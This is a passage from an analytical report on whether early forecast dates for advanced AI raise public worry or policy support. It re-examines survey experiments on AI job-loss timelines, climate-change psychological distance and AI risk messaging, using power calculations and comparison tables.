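The abstract gives no effect sizes, but we can roughly estimate from the number of participants how large an effect the experiment could have detected. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and chance alone would typically shift the difference between two groups by √(2/610), or about 0.057 standard deviations. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a difference would have to be at least 1.96 times that, or about 0.11 standard deviations.

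A true effect of exactly 0.11 would pass that threshold only half the time, because chance would push the observed difference below 0.11 as often as above it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which they call 80% power. This requires a further margin of 0.84 times the typical chance variation:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/610) ≈ 0.16

The table gives the same calculation for other effects.

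| True effect (d) | Chance of detecting it with 610 people per group | People per group needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 6,280 |
| 0.08 | 29% | 2,450 |
| 0.16 | 80% | 610 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 390 |

An effect of 0.16 standard deviations is about a quarter of a point on a seven-point worry scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, or 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question with support near 50%. If the 2026 text had raised support for a basic income from 50% to 54%, the experiment would have had less than a one in three chance of detecting it, even though a 4-point gain from changing one number in a leaflet would matter to a campaign.

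The experiment does rule out large effects. If the difference between two groups isn't significant, the observed d is below about 0.11, and its 95% confidence interval stops below about 0.22. A medium effect of 0.5 is far outside that range. So the early dates didn't make the average reader much more worried, although they may have had a small effect in either direction. These figures are approximate, since unequal groups or survey weights would make the results less precise, and adjusting for respondents' characteristics could make them more precise.

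An effect of 0.08 is worth planning for because the multi-laboratory replication found an effect of that size when testing whether a distant date makes people think more abstractly. Detecting it with Menon and Zhang's four-group design would take almost 10,000 people. With only two groups, one given an early date and the other a late one, a study of the same 2,440 people could reliably detect a difference of about 0.11. Asking about worry both before and after the text would help even more. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.7, the first would account for about half the variation in the second, which would improve precision almost as much as doubling the sample. But some respondents might repeat their first answer to be consistent.

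### Whether 2060 was more worrying than 2026

According to the UC Merced release, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's claim that 2060 "actually generated more worry" than 2026 doesn't follow from this result. If the claim were true, a warning with a late date would work better than one with an early date.

"Significant" and "not significant" show only whether a group's difference from the control group passed a threshold. Two nearly equal effects can fall on either side of it, so it is a mistake to read the labels as two different sizes of effect. The figures below are invented, but they reproduce the reported pattern for worry with 610 people per group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero.

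| Comparison | Invented effect on worry (d) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 text and control | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 2030 text and control | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 2060 text and control | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 | 0.02 |
| All three texts and control | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 2060 text and 2026 text | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.38 |

In this example 2060 is the only date with a significant effect, and the three texts together also have one. Yet the difference between 2060 and 2026 could easily be chance. To find out whether the effects of two texts differ, a researcher has to subtract one from the other:

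(2060 − control) − (2026 − control) = 2060 − 2026

The control group cancels out, so the right test compares the readers of the two texts directly. The release reports that readers of imminent dates weren't significantly more alarmed than readers of distant ones, but supporting the ranking would require showing that they were significantly less alarmed.

Making several comparisons also raised the risk of a false positive. Even if none of the texts had any effect, comparing three groups with the same control group would produce at least one significant difference more than 10% of the time, unless the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. With several outcomes, the probability is higher. The increase across the three texts combined suggests that they did raise worry a little, but chance may explain why the 2060 group was the one with a significant result.

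ScienceBlog also describes the question as one about job loss "within the next decade". If so, the 2060 result is odd, because that forecast puts the losses 26 years after the end of the period respondents were rating. Readers might have reasoned that AI able to replace most workers by 2060 would start replacing some of them much earlier. Or they might have reacted to the list of professions and ignored the year.

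Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 date raised worry because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This is plausible, since a nurse who read the 2026 text in March 2024 might have seen nothing on the ward that would replace the staff within two years. But Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their design didn't test the credibility of expert forecasts. Researchers could test the explanation by asking readers how believable the forecast was. They could also ask readers for their own expected date before they read anything, then check whether the 2026 text raised more worry among people who already expected AI soon.

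Construal-level theory could also explain why a distant date would cause more worry. But the experiment hasn't established that there is a difference between the dates to explain.

### Why the policy results may not be about dates

Zhang had obtained similar policy results in three earlier experiments, which the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) summarises. Raising people's awareness of workplace automation didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers or reduce opposition to globalization. Zhang published this work in 2022, two years before the experiment on timelines. The results suggest that Americans' opinions about government help for workers are hard to change with information about automation, with or without a date.

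This may be because basic income and retraining involve familiar arguments about taxes, work and the role of government, and many people had opinions on them long before they heard of ChatGPT. If someone thinks a basic income would discourage work, hearing that AI may arrive in 2026 gives them no reason to change their mind, though they might expect the policy sooner.

Americans also did not expect labour market disruption to increase with time, according to GovAI's *Trend across time*, part of its 2019 report on public opinion. Researchers who forecast AI tend to expect job losses to grow with its abilities, so for them a date implies how much disruption to expect by then. A reader who doesn't share that expectation may learn little from the date.

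An experiment like this may also be a poor guide to behaviour outside a survey. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) warn that much research on automation and politics asks people to imagine losing their job to AI, which can strongly affect their answers. They point to Andrew Yang, whose 2020 presidential campaign centred on technological unemployment and won over few voters. If surveys do exaggerate people's reactions, Menon and Zhang's results on policy are more convincing, because even the exaggerated reaction was too small to detect.

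Respondents read one short text once, so the experiment could miss gradual changes of mind among people who hear early dates for years from several sources they trust. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that a single survey can't track how individuals' views change over time.

### From job loss to catastrophe

All these results are about jobs. Menon and Zhang didn't ask respondents whether AI might kill large numbers of people or escape human control, or about safety tests for AI companies. Applying the results to warnings about catastrophe is a guess, and there are reasons to expect the date to matter either less or more in such warnings.

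The date could matter less in a warning about human extinction than in one about jobs. Anyone over 30 in March 2024 will be over 66 in 2060, and many of them will have retired, so for most American adults the choice between 2026 and 2060 largely determined whether their own job was at risk. If such a large change in personal stakes had no clear effect on worry, it is hard to see why the date would have more effect when the threat is extinction, which also endangers people's children and grandchildren.

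Governments can respond to job losses after they start, by introducing a basic income or helping workers retrain, so an early date makes these policies only somewhat more urgent. Independent safety tests, however, are useful only if they take place before a company builds a dangerous system, so a reader who believed the early date would have a strong reason to want them now. Many people also have less settled opinions about safety tests than about welfare, which could make them easier to persuade, although support for safety standards is already very high.

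An experiment could settle this by using the same dates in texts about job loss and texts about catastrophe, and asking about policies suited to each. It would need many participants, because comparing the date's effect across the two topics involves twice the variance of a single comparison between two groups. With 610 people in each of the four groups, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.23 between the two effects. Detecting a difference of 0.08 would take about 4,900 people per group.

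### What has changed since March 2024

More Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than when Menon and Zhang ran their survey. The best comparison comes from Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*, because Pew asked about the next 20 years in both 2024 and 2026. The share of US adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%, while the share who expected more jobs stayed at 5%. Young adults have also grown more worried, according to McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), from the same research programme.

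People increasingly have this worry about their own households. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% feared that AI could put them or someone they live with out of work. The figure was similar across age groups, which is a little surprising given Pew's findings on young adults, though the two polls asked different questions. Berkowitz's *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (2026) reports a survey of more than 7,300 adults, many of whom also expect the economy to grow without creating jobs.

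The most detailed evidence on workers comes from Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. In the last wave, they asked all respondents for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) within two years. The average answer was 20% overall, 25% among workers who used generative AI in their job, and 18% among those who didn't.

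A 20% risk over two years, spread evenly, is about 10.6% a year. Hartley and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in which workers put their risk of losing their job for any reason over the next twelve months at 13%. Taken literally, the two figures would mean that AI now accounts for most of the job loss that workers expect, unless they also expect more job loss overall. But the typical worker may not expect a 20% risk, because that figure is an average. Among workers who didn't use AI in their job, 53% put the risk below 5%, so a minority with very high estimates must have raised the average considerably.

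These figures can't show how much fear has grown since the experiment. Hartley and colleagues didn't ask about job loss in their first wave, and in the next four they asked only people who used AI at work, so they have no comparable figure for all workers before March 2026.

They did find that fear increases with use. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, using AI at work for ten more hours a week was associated with an estimated risk 3.2 percentage points higher. Workers with above-average fear were more likely to use AI for tasks such as programming and mathematics, while those with below-average fear were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think people learn how replaceable they are by watching AI do a central part of their job. People who fear replacement may also use AI more to keep up. The fear didn't reflect what had happened in the labour market,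 where the researchers found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to it.

Relatively few people seem to have lost a job to AI by 2026, the earliest date in the experiment. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a national poll of 1,250 employed adults, in which about 3% had lost a job because of AI and 6% had moved into a role that AI created. The poll probably understates the losses because it left out people who had lost a job and not found another. Even so, the readers who doubted that AI would replace nurses and teachers by 2026 were right.

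No later published experiment appears to have randomly varied the date of advanced AI, so nobody knows whether Menon and Zhang would get the same results now. To keep the same distances, an experiment run at the end of 2026 would have to use dates around 2028, 2032 and 2062. A forecast for 2028 might seem more believable now than a forecast for 2026 did in March 2024, because by the end of 2025 more than a third of US workers used generative AI in their job. But it may also have little effect on a worker who thinks there is a 25% chance of losing their job to AI within two years, because that worker has already considered an early date. To separate these possibilities, a new experiment would have to ask respondents what they expect, and how much they use AI, before showing them any date.

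## Whether making a risk feel closer raises concern and policy support

The argument for giving an early date assumes that the message makes the risk feel closer, and that people who feel closer to the risk worry more or want more done about it. If the message barely changes how close the risk feels, any resulting increase in concern or policy support will be limited. This probably happened in the experiment on job losses, where the dates hardly affected how soon people expected automation.

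Most tests of both links come from research on climate change, because campaigners have long assumed that people would do more about it if it felt less remote. Few of these tests changed only the date. Most changed the place or the victims, either along with the date or instead of it.

### From the message to felt closeness

*Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019) describes the climate experiment most like a test of timeline framing. In Perth in 2015, the researchers showed students a video map of falling rainfall in Western Australia. They changed the years on the map so that severe drought arrived in 2014, 2050 or 2085, and adjusted a short message after the video to match. The students then rated how distant climate change felt, and could give any part of a $10 payment to a local conservation charity.

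Changing the drought's stated date by 71 years made no detectable difference to how distant climate change felt (p = 0.80) or to donations, which averaged about $6. Students who saw the 2014 date said they were slightly less willing to act for the environment than the others, though this could be chance (p = 0.09). The researchers suggest that a drought that had already arrived may have seemed less harmful because it was familiar to the students.

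Only about 91 students saw each date, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. Every version also included the sentence "Climate change is happening now", which may have made the later droughts feel nearer. Even so, a change of seven decades is about as strong as a date manipulation can get.

Wang and colleagues also describe a method that did make a future date feel closer. In 2010, Bashir and colleagues asked people to mark the year 2020 on a line that ended in either 2025 or 2085. People whose line ended in 2085, which put 2020 near the start, felt closer to 2020. Feeling closer predicted stronger environmental intentions, although the effects were small. Participants didn't have to accept a new forecast, because everyone marked the same year and only the line's end date differed.

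Changing the place has been about as unreliable as changing the date in making a risk feel closer. *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) compared two texts on the effects of climate change, one about the UK and one about the world, each with more than 20 references to its location. In a pilot study with 89 people, the UK text did not make climate change feel closer. In the main experiment, which had 330 UK residents and added some questions to reinforce the location, the UK text made it feel closer by about 0.19 standard deviations, narrowly missing significance (p = 0.08). *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* (Seger, Burkardt and colleagues, 2026) tried to bring climate change closer both socially and in time, with inconsistent effects on felt distance.

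One reason may be that climate change already feels close, so a message can do little to make it feel closer. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed opinion polls and found that most people see climate change as happening now and nearby. According to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the review covered 27 polls from countries including China, the US and the UK, and almost half of US respondents already thought so in 1997.

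The effect is clearer in health research. In three studies reported in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, Chandran and Menon (2004) described health hazards as occurring either "every day" or "every year". Both phrases refer to the present, but "every day" made the hazard feel closer and more concrete. It also increased people's anxiety, their intention to take precautions and their estimates of their own risk. *How to make a risk seem riskier*, which identifies one of the hazards as mononucleosis (glandular fever), contrasts this result with a rival theory, the ratio bias. That theory predicts that people react to the larger count, so 36,500 deaths a year should sound worse than 100 a day.

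Time wording can therefore raise perceived risk, but "every day" describes how often something happens, while 2029 is a claim about when something will first happen. Readers have no reason to find "every day" less believable than "every year". Such wording also only fits harms that already occur at some rate, so it would suit a warning about fraud committed with AI better than one about losing control of AI.

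### From felt closeness to concern and support

People who feel close to climate change often care more about it. In the Perth experiment, students who felt further from it reported less willingness to act (a correlation of −0.36) and gave less money (−0.22), whichever date they saw. But felt distance correlated even more strongly with scepticism about climate change (0.59). Some students may have called it distant because they doubted it, or because they didn't want to give anything up. In two earlier surveys by Wang and colleagues, each of about 217 Australians, felt closeness predicted environmental behaviour in the first but not the second, once the researchers controlled for scepticism and other traits.

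The wider literature is just as mixed. Van Valkengoed and colleagues found 26 studies on whether people who see climate change as closer take more climate action, and only 9 reported that they do, according to Lab Manager. In some, people who thought climate change mainly affects distant places were more willing to support action. Of 30 experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer, 25 did not increase climate action.

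Five successes in 30 experiments is a poor record for a popular strategy, but it is more than chance alone would likely produce. If none of the messages had any effect, about one experiment in 40 would still show a significant increase, so we would expect fewer than one among these 30. Either some of the messages worked, or journals favoured the experiments in which they seemed to. The count also can't distinguish no effect from one too small for most of the experiments to detect.

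*Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation*, an online experiment in Germany, is one of the exceptions. People were less willing to take low-cost steps against climate change when the consequences were further away, though here the distance was in space and social ties. Another possible exception is an experiment by Soliman and colleagues, which *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* summarises. Making climate change feel closer in time had no effect alone, and neither did information about social norms, but together they increased both intentions and behaviour.

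The two experiments by Brügger and colleagues show how a closer risk could matter without raising average support. In the first, 80 psychology students in the UK read a text that mentioned either the UK or the whole world three times. Average support for policies to cut emissions was 3.58 out of 5 after the UK text and 3.54 after the other. What differed was the basis of people's judgements of risk:

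| Link with perceived risk (standardised) | UK text | World text |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of climate change | 0.34 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Scepticism about climate change | 0.10 (not significant) | −0.58 |

Among students who read the UK text, those who were more frightened saw more risk, and scepticism made no clear difference. Among those who read the world text, sceptics saw much less risk, and fear made no clear difference. Brügger and colleagues had predicted this pattern from construal-level theory, treating fear as a concrete reaction and scepticism as an abstract belief. If dates worked the same way, an early date would make doubts about AI affect perceived risk less, contrary to the prediction that sceptics will discount the whole message. But the UK text contained no claims that a sceptic would find more surprising than those in the world text. The two groups also answered different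 questions, one about local risk and the other about global risk.

The second experiment, with the 330 UK residents, tested whether fear was the cause. Participants read one of the two texts and also watched either a frightening or a calm video about climate change. The frightening video raised fear but did not affect perceived risk or policy support, whichever text people read. The earlier pattern returned only when the researchers analysed the results by how much fear people reported, and then only for perceived risk and personal intentions, not for policy support. This result is again a correlation, so people may have felt afraid because they saw a large risk.

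The UK text did raise perceived personal and local risk in this experiment, by about 0.25 standard deviations. Support for climate policies was 3.37 with the UK text and 3.36 with the world text. So a message can persuade people that a danger will reach them without increasing their support for a policy against it.

### When people are told to assume the date

In an experiment, people can be asked to assume a date that they might reject if they read it in an article. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans’ Climate Change Preferences* (Wang, Tan and Tsai, 2025) used this approach in a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a scenario independently to estimate the effect of each. In it, 700 US Republicans each imagined five floods, giving 3,500 responses. Each flood would happen in one year or in one decade, in the respondent's own county or a far-away state, and was "slightly"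 or "extremely" likely. It would hit areas with many Republican or many Democratic voters, and would either kill around 100 people or injure a handful.

Deadlier floods raised support for climate action and willingness to discuss it by 3 to 10 percentage points, and floods in Republican areas raised them by 2 to 5 points. Time, place and likelihood generally had no significant effect. This test had roughly 1,750 responses for each date, which makes it much more precise than the one in Perth.

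The likelihood result makes the timing result harder to interpret. Almost any account of risk implies that an extremely likely flood should worry people more than a slightly likely one. If respondents didn't react to that difference, they may have skimmed the details about likelihood and timing and noticed only the deaths and the party. The gap between one year and ten is also much smaller than the gap between 2029 and 2059, and Republicans' views on climate policy are unusually hard to change. The experiment still counts against the idea that an early date raises concern and policy support as long as people accept it.

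### Preventing a harm or preparing for it

A near danger might also change which policies people prefer. In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) asked each of 2,182 people in Germany to divide €10 between projects that limit climate change and projects that help Germany cope with it. Participants couldn't keep any of the money, and the researchers paid out a randomly chosen 10% of the decisions. Before deciding, most participants read a text describing a slight or drastic increase in extreme weather, either in Germany this decade or across the world until 2100.

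| Text | Average amount given to prevention |
|---|---|
| Germany, this decade, slight increase | €5.77 |
| Germany, this decade, drastic increase | €5.33 |
| World, until 2100, slight increase | €5.51 |
| World, until 2100, drastic increase | €5.87 |
| No text about extreme weather | €5.30 |

Among people who read about drastic increases, those given the near version gave about €0.53 less to prevention than those given the distant one, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Heckenhahn and colleagues conclude that stressing near damage may push people towards adaptation. However, people who read the near and drastic text split the money almost exactly as people who read no such text did. This comparison is rough because the group without the text had only 188 people and differed somewhat in age and gender. But it suggests that the distant warning raised giving to prevention at least as much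 as the near one lowered it.

The near and distant texts differed in time, place and population at once, so the date alone may not have caused the difference in results. The texts did change how distant climate change felt to participants, but this feeling mostly didn't predict how they split the money.

An early date for advanced AI could similarly make people favour retraining or emergency planning over safety tests before companies build a system. This is more plausible for job losses than for human extinction, which people can't adapt to. The German experiment fixed the total at €10, so it can't show whether a warning that a risk is near would raise support for both kinds of policy.

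### Stories about the reader's own life

The largest increases in felt closeness come from a method that doesn't use dates. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a language-model system that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story in which a policy risk affects their own lives. The system supplies an opening and suggests short continuations, and the participant writes the rest over six or seven minutes.

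The first experiment, with 1,007 US adults, was about science funding. One group wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist's appointment because of cuts to training grants. The second experiment, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts daily life. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same issue, and another used the same writing system for an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. To measure how close the risk felt, participants then rated how relevant it was to them and how easily they could imagine it. They also answered questions about policy.

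The table gives the differences in standard deviations. The last row is the second row minus the first and isn't in the paper.

| Comparison | Closeness, science funding | Policy attitudes, science funding | Closeness, satellites | Policy attitudes, satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal story and expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Personal story and unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.90 | 0.67 |
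| Expert-written story and unrelated writing | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but changed attitudes far more on satellites. The expert-written stories (last row) made both risks feel about half a standard deviation closer than unrelated writing did, but increased support little or not at all.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It multiplies the story's effect on closeness by the strength of the link between closeness and attitudes among people in the same group. Random assignment justifies treating only the first number as causal, because nobody randomly assigned people a level of closeness. People who already wanted to protect satellites may have found the attack easier to relate to, and people who enjoyed the writing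 may have rated everything higher. Those who enjoyed it did report both more closeness and more support.

The questions about closeness and attitudes also overlapped. Participants answered both in the same sitting, and the attitude questions included how much they personally benefit from US science and how important satellite security is to them. A person who calls an issue relevant to their life will probably also call it important to them, even if neither belief caused the other.

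The science-funding results show how misleading such an estimate can be. The analysis attributes to closeness a gain in support of 0.33 standard deviations over unrelated writing, but the total gain was only 0.10. For both figures to be right, the story must have reduced support by about 0.23 in some other way. Some participants said they became absorbed in their own predicament and stopped thinking about funding policy, which hints at this. A simpler explanation is that part of the link between closeness and attitudes is not causal. Ashkinaze and colleagues calculate that a hidden common cause would have to be fairly strong to explain the whole indirect effect, but they don't claim to have proved that closeness changed attitudes.

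The effects tended to be smaller among people who already knew the issue. In the science-funding experiment, among people with low familiarity, the personal story raised closeness by 0.55 standard deviations and support by 0.32 compared with the expert-written one. Among people with more familiarity, closeness rose by 0.16 and support hardly changed. The satellite experiment had a similar but weaker pattern, and even people with more familiarity became more supportive. The researchers think closeness changes attitudes more when people haven't yet settled their opinions. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. But the two experiments also differed in their questions and scenarios, so this explanation remains a guess.

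A personal story about somebody else may not have the same effect. For the dissertation *Communicating Proximity*, Kirkpatrick (2022) showed US adults media reports on the economic threat from AI, some describing the general pattern and others individual cases. The general reports made AI's effects feel closer, contrary to what construal-level theory predicts. Perhaps readers think an article about one dismissed translator only concerns translators, but recognize that a figure for the whole workforce includes them.

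Kirkpatrick also found that people were more willing to share the general reports, apparently because AI felt closer and therefore more threatening. That explanation relies on another mediation analysis, with two intermediate steps, so the same doubts apply. The result also may not extend to policy support, since people may share a worrying article without wanting a law.

### What carries over to AI

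Climate change is a hard case for messages about closeness because most people already think it has begun, and many hold views on it that match their party's. Opinion about advanced AI is less uniform. Most Swedes in the 2024 survey doubted that AI would ever do every job, so a message could in principle make that prospect feel much closer to them. People may also have less settled views on safety tests for AI companies than on carbon taxes, which would make them more like the participants who wrote about satellites. The null results on climate could therefore understate the effect of making advanced AI feel closer.

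Other differences point the opposite way. Climate harm is already visible, so a communicator can make it feel near by showing a flooded street in the reader's own town, but nobody can show a catastrophe from AI that has escaped human control. Climate scientists also broadly agree that the harm exists, and most of the messages in these experiments changed only the emphasis. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI will arrive early, as the wide spread of the LEAP forecasts shows. Messages about AI can therefore also fail because presenting the risk as closer may make it less believable.

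The first link is probably weak for AI too. In Perth, changing the date from 2085 to 2014 didn't make a familiar danger feel nearer, and it is hard to see why a date would do more for an unfamiliar one. Showing how the danger would affect the reader's own job, bank account or hospital looks more promising and doesn't require a date, but each detail gives readers something specific to doubt. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint about the personal stories, and one participant called theirs "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

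## Tests that compare AI's present harms with future catastrophe

People who warn about AI also disagree about whether to discuss extinction at all while AI is already causing smaller harms, often describing this as a choice between the present and the future. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Researchers have since tested both kinds of message, and campaigners cite the results as evidence that warnings about near-term harm work better.

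Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about catastrophe makes people care less about problems such as bias and misinformation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked Americans to choose between messages on six themes, including jobs, children and existential risk. Both studies help with deciding which harms to warn about, but they are weak evidence about the effect of timing, because human extinction differs from present job losses in more than its date. It is also far worse, outside anyone's experience and hard for many readers to believe. The UC Merced experiment is a cleaner test of timing because it used different dates (2026, 2030 and 2060) for the same harm.

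| | Hoes and Gilardi | Trippenbach and colleagues | UC Merced experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | Present harms, catastrophe or benefits | Theme and style of message | The predicted year |
| Time of the harm | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Kind of harm | Differs | Differs | Same |
| Severity | Differs | Differs | Same |
| Familiarity | Differs | Differs | Same |
| Plausibility | Differs | Differs | May differ, but only because of the date |

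Using the first two studies to choose a date raises another problem. A harm that has already happened needs no forecast, but a catastrophe in 2029 or 2059 is a prediction that a reader can reject. So even if people respond more to present harms than to future ones, they might not respond more to a catastrophe predicted for 2029 than to one predicted for 2059.

### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

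Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, depending on the group. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

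Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within the next ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. The table gives the effects of the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. The adjusted p-values account for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three experiments.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
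|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
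| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines about catastrophe made catastrophe seem more possible. If answers on the five-point scale had a typical standard deviation of about 1.2, the first two effects are a little over 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention but respectable for five headlines. For the capability question, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which makes it harder to say what changed. Hoes and Gilardi noticed after the first experiment that this wording might mix likelihood with impact, and added separate questions.

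The perceived impact of immediate risks fell by 0.42 points in May, which is the only result that looks like distraction. The fall narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and the same rating rose slightly in June. The unadjusted p-value in June was 0.45, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4. A fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is therefore unlikely, at least among people like the June participants. In February, the headlines made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm.

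Hoes and Gilardi conclude that existential warnings don't reduce concern about immediate harms. Their results section is more cautious than the paper's title, reporting no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Their conclusion seems right for individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding as evidence about individuals, but points out that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The same paper cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Readers can worry about both kinds of harm more easily than a regulator can fund inspections for both from one budget.

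Participants in every group rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presents this as greater worry about the present than about the future. But the likelihood question used the same ten-year period for every harm. Someone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 and someone who never expected one should both have given it a low rating, so the ratings don't show how much of the gap arose because participants thought catastrophe was further away.

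Hoes's own announcement of the paper, which *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reproduces, contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom", a phrase that suggests disbelief more than distance. The impact ratings are also odd. When participants had to suppose each outcome had occurred, they rated existential risks about as significant as immediate ones, although human extinction would obviously be worse than biased hiring software. Perhaps many couldn't set aside their doubts, or gave everything high ratings.

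### Which messages people chose

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, a polling method that makes people choose between messages instead of rating each one. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages picked at random. On these numbers, each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample. In the simplest form of scoring, a message that people chose as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times would score (1,200 − 500) / 3,500 = 0.2. A score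 of zero means people chose the message as most and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk had the lowest score overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, but ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

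This is good evidence about which of these messages people prefer, but MaxDiff scores are relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. The test had no control group that read nothing, and it recorded choices between messages, not whether people signed petitions. Its results don't conflict with those of Hoes and Gilardi, because a warning about extinction can make people more concerned and still score lower than a warning about their jobs.

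Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. The average score for mental health was pulled down by one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, and was about zero without it. Different messages on extinction might also have done better or worse, which Trippenbach and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call for more testing.

All four named authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI or public policy. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which produced *On the Razor's Edge*, a report on which groups are ready for civic action on AI. Bhambra works for the campaign agency Blue State, and Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They state that their paper aims to mobilise the public. They had no obvious motive to make extinction messages look weak, since they take the risk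 seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes from a survey in June, so the test could vindicate a strategy it favoured.

Trippenbach and colleagues don't report that any message gave a date. They kept the messages similar in length and compared themes and styles, such as storytelling or appeals to consensus. Even if a message mentioned a year, the analysis can't isolate its effect.

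*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, describes a randomised British trial from March 2026 in which the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about various AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction also came last in the American test. Job loss came first in that test but well behind environmental harm in the British one, which used a different list of harms.

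The post lists "temporal proximity" among the things that lead people to act. But Social Change Lab's Manifund funding proposal for its message tests, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a plan to vary the kind of harm and doesn't mention varying the date. If the trial followed that plan, it didn't assign participants near or distant versions of the same harm. People who felt that a harm was close may have been more willing to act, but that correlation could have the same causes as the correlations in the climate research.

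### Nearness or concreteness

On one reading of these tests, the further off a harm is, the less people do about it. Job losses and harm to children are in the news now, and extinction isn't. A campaigner who accepts this reading should give the earliest date for a catastrophe that the evidence allows.

The other reading is that people respond to concrete harms that could affect them or somebody they love. A parent can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, but "loss of control" is too vague to picture. On this view, changing the predicted date of a catastrophe from 2059 to 2029 wouldn't make people much more worried.

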